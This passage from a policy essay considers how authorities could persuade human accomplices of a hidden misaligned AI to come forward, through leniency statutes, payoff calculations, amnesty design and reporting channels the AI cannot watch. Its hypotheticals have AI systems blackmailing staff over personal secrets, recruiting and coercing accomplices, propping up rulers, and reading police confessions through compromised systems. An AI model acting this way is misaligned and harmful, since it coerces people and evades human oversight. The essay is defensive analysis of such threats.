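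Relationships with other people offer a slower way out. According to Bloomberg Government, the complaint describes Gavalas expressing doubts and worrying about his family in his last days. This suggests that an intense bond with a chatbot doesn't necessarily end older ones, though it doesn't show that anyone could have changed the outcome. People close to an accomplice could keep in touch without demanding that he renounce the AI first. An accomplice may also be ill, in which case he would need medical care before police questioning.

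### People under threat

The best reason for optimism about threatened accomplices is that they already want to leave. Most people abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army escaped even though they were under armed guard, and an AI's accomplices have no such guards watching them. Authorities can help them leave by offering leniency for their crimes and protection from any violence the AI can pay for.

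Prosecutors can't help, however, when the AI threatens to reveal a secret that has nothing to do with the law, such as the fictional Kyle's affair. Someone in his position can remove the AI's leverage only by telling his wife himself or accepting that she will find out. Employers could help by promising that staff who report blackmail won't lose their jobs over the secret behind it. Without that promise, the employees with access to the most sensitive systems would have the most reason to keep quiet.

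Fear makes people demand near certainty that a promise will be kept. In the earlier example, the accomplice had to be about 94% sure that the prosecutor would keep his word. A handler can therefore defeat the offer by raising a modest doubt, without proving that the police are lying. One widely reported case in which a prosecutor broke a promise could create that doubt.

### Powerful people who profit

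A president who runs his army with an AI's help would gain little from leniency offered by prosecutors he controls. He stays with the AI because of what would happen to him if he lost power after what he has done with it. He might fight on, like the rulers who became less willing to flee abroad once exile no longer protected them.

The AI may have no use for an accomplice after it wins, which gives him one strong reason to leave. Suppose that keeping power is worth 100 to him, that his side has a 60% chance of winning, and that h is the chance that the AI then lets him keep his position. If he gets nothing otherwise, staying is worth 0.6 × h × 100, or 60h. A safe retirement worth 25 is better whenever h is below about 42%. So it may be more useful to persuade him that the AI will discard him than that it will lose.

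Other governments could also offer a ruler a replacement for what the AI gives him. When Washington makes such an offer to the countries courted by Agent-4, more than a dozen refuse because they distrust American power and each can see that its rivals are still using Agent-4. A joint offer from several states might work better, especially if it let the ruler present the change as his own success.

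Letting a ruler responsible for mass killings retire in comfort could be a large-scale injustice. It would outrage the survivors, and an international court might not honor the deal. In such cases, it makes more sense to approach the people below him. An officer who maintains the AI's servers has less to lose and can do almost as much damage to the AI by leaving.

### When people would come forward

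Suppose that an accomplice faces a penalty of 100 but will go unpunished if the AI wins, and that confessing brings a smaller, certain penalty. The largest penalty he would accept for confessing then depends on two guesses, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | Chance that the AI wins | Chance he is caught if it loses | Largest penalty he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about the AI | 50% | 40% | 20 |
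| Exposed but still running | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| Clearly losing | 10% | 90% | 81 |
| Close to winning | 90% | 80% | 8 |

A government has to offer the most generous terms when a confession would be most useful to it. By the time accomplices will accept almost any terms, the AI is nearly beaten and their evidence matters less. The figures also leave out the risk that a victorious AI would take revenge on an accomplice who confessed, which would make him demand more, and the possibility that its victory would be a disaster for him too. If he comes to believe it would be, the AI's chance of winning becomes a reason to leave.

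Most accomplices will probably wait to defect, as Italian mafiosi and American cartel members did. An accomplice who has never heard his handler described as a misaligned AI has even less reason to leave early. The largest wave of defections would therefore come soon after the AI is exposed, perhaps within days, when accomplices learn whom they have been serving and the AI still needs them. A parliament that began drafting an offer only then would be too late for that wave.

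There is still a case for trying earlier, because one confession from a well-placed accomplice could expose the AI. That would justify a very generous bargain.

### Who could make a credible offer

A statute that binds prosecutors is worth much more to an accomplice than a detective's promise to put in a good word. It should state the penalty for each kind of act, so that he knows what he faces before he gives his name. Thomas Kwoyelo's case in Uganda shows the danger of leaving courts to decide later how the law treats serious crimes. Governments would also have to agree to honour each other's promises.

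An independent lawyer could test the offer for him by describing the case to prosecutors without naming him and getting their answer in writing. State funding would help, because many accomplices would be short of money and none could safely explain why they needed a lawyer.

AI companies may notice an accomplice before the police do. O'Brien reports that in June 2025 OpenAI found an account that a person was using to further violent activities, and considered telling the police. It banned the account, but the person opened another and killed eight people in British Columbia the following February. A ban alone can stop a company from seeing what someone is doing without making anyone safer. In the Gavalas case, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint lists 38 flags for sensitive content on his account. CBS News quotes the complaint as saying that "no human ever intervened",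 but also that no self-harm detection was triggered, so it is unclear what the flags meant.

A company could put a user it is worried about in touch with someone who can help, but it would be a bad place for him to confess. His confession might become evidence in a lawsuit against the company, so the company has an interest in what he says and to whom. It also can't give him immunity.

### A channel the AI can't watch or copy

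An accomplice whose phone an AI monitors could not safely use a reporting chatbot like Ukraine's, even a genuine one, so he would need to talk to someone in person.

An accomplice could ask for help more safely in a place where people go anyway than at a police station, because a handler who tracks his location would notice a visit to the police. In 2020 Spain's Canary Islands introduced a scheme in which victims of domestic violence could ask a pharmacist for a "Mask-19", and the pharmacist would call for help. An AI could learn such a code word, but it could not easily tell whether he had used it unless his phone was listening, so he would have to leave the phone at home or write his request on paper.

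The receiving end of the reporting channel also needs protection. If a police force uses an AI system to transcribe interviews or sort tips, and that system is a copy of the accomplice's handler, the handler may read his confession before the detective does. Police should therefore record first interviews on paper or on computers with no outside connection. This would be slow and would deter some people. People who have only received a suspicious offer could still use an online form, since they have less to fear and account for more of the reports.

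### Whether an advance amnesty would invite recruits

The objection that leniency encourages people to join is serious here, because an AI's recruits would mostly be volunteers. An AI could even mention any amnesty when recruiting them and say they can always change their minds.

However, the same offer of amnesty makes each recruit more likely to report the AI, which is a danger to any AI that has to stay hidden. Suppose it has five accomplices, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that nobody reports it for a year is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. If an amnesty raises the monthly chance to 3%, that falls to 16%. If the amnesty also doubles the number of recruits to ten, it falls to about 3%.

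The calculation assumes that accomplices decide independently and that the authorities believe the first report. It also leaves out what the extra recruits do in the meantime, when ten people could do terrible harm in a month. The objection is much stronger for an AI that no longer needed secrecy, because it would lose little from being reported.

A deadline or a cut-off date would reduce the risk, as with any leniency offer, and full immunity could be limited to minor acts, such as renting property. A government could draft an offer now that covers only past crimes, and announce it on the day it exposes an AI. But that would be too late to persuade an accomplice who might have exposed the AI earlier.

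Killings are the hardest case. Full immunity would be unjust, and recruits might count on it. Offering killers no leniency would give the worst offenders no reason to stop, and they may know the most about the AI's plans. A long fixed sentence instead of life imprisonment, with protection for their families, would give them a reason to confess while giving recruits very little encouragement to kill.
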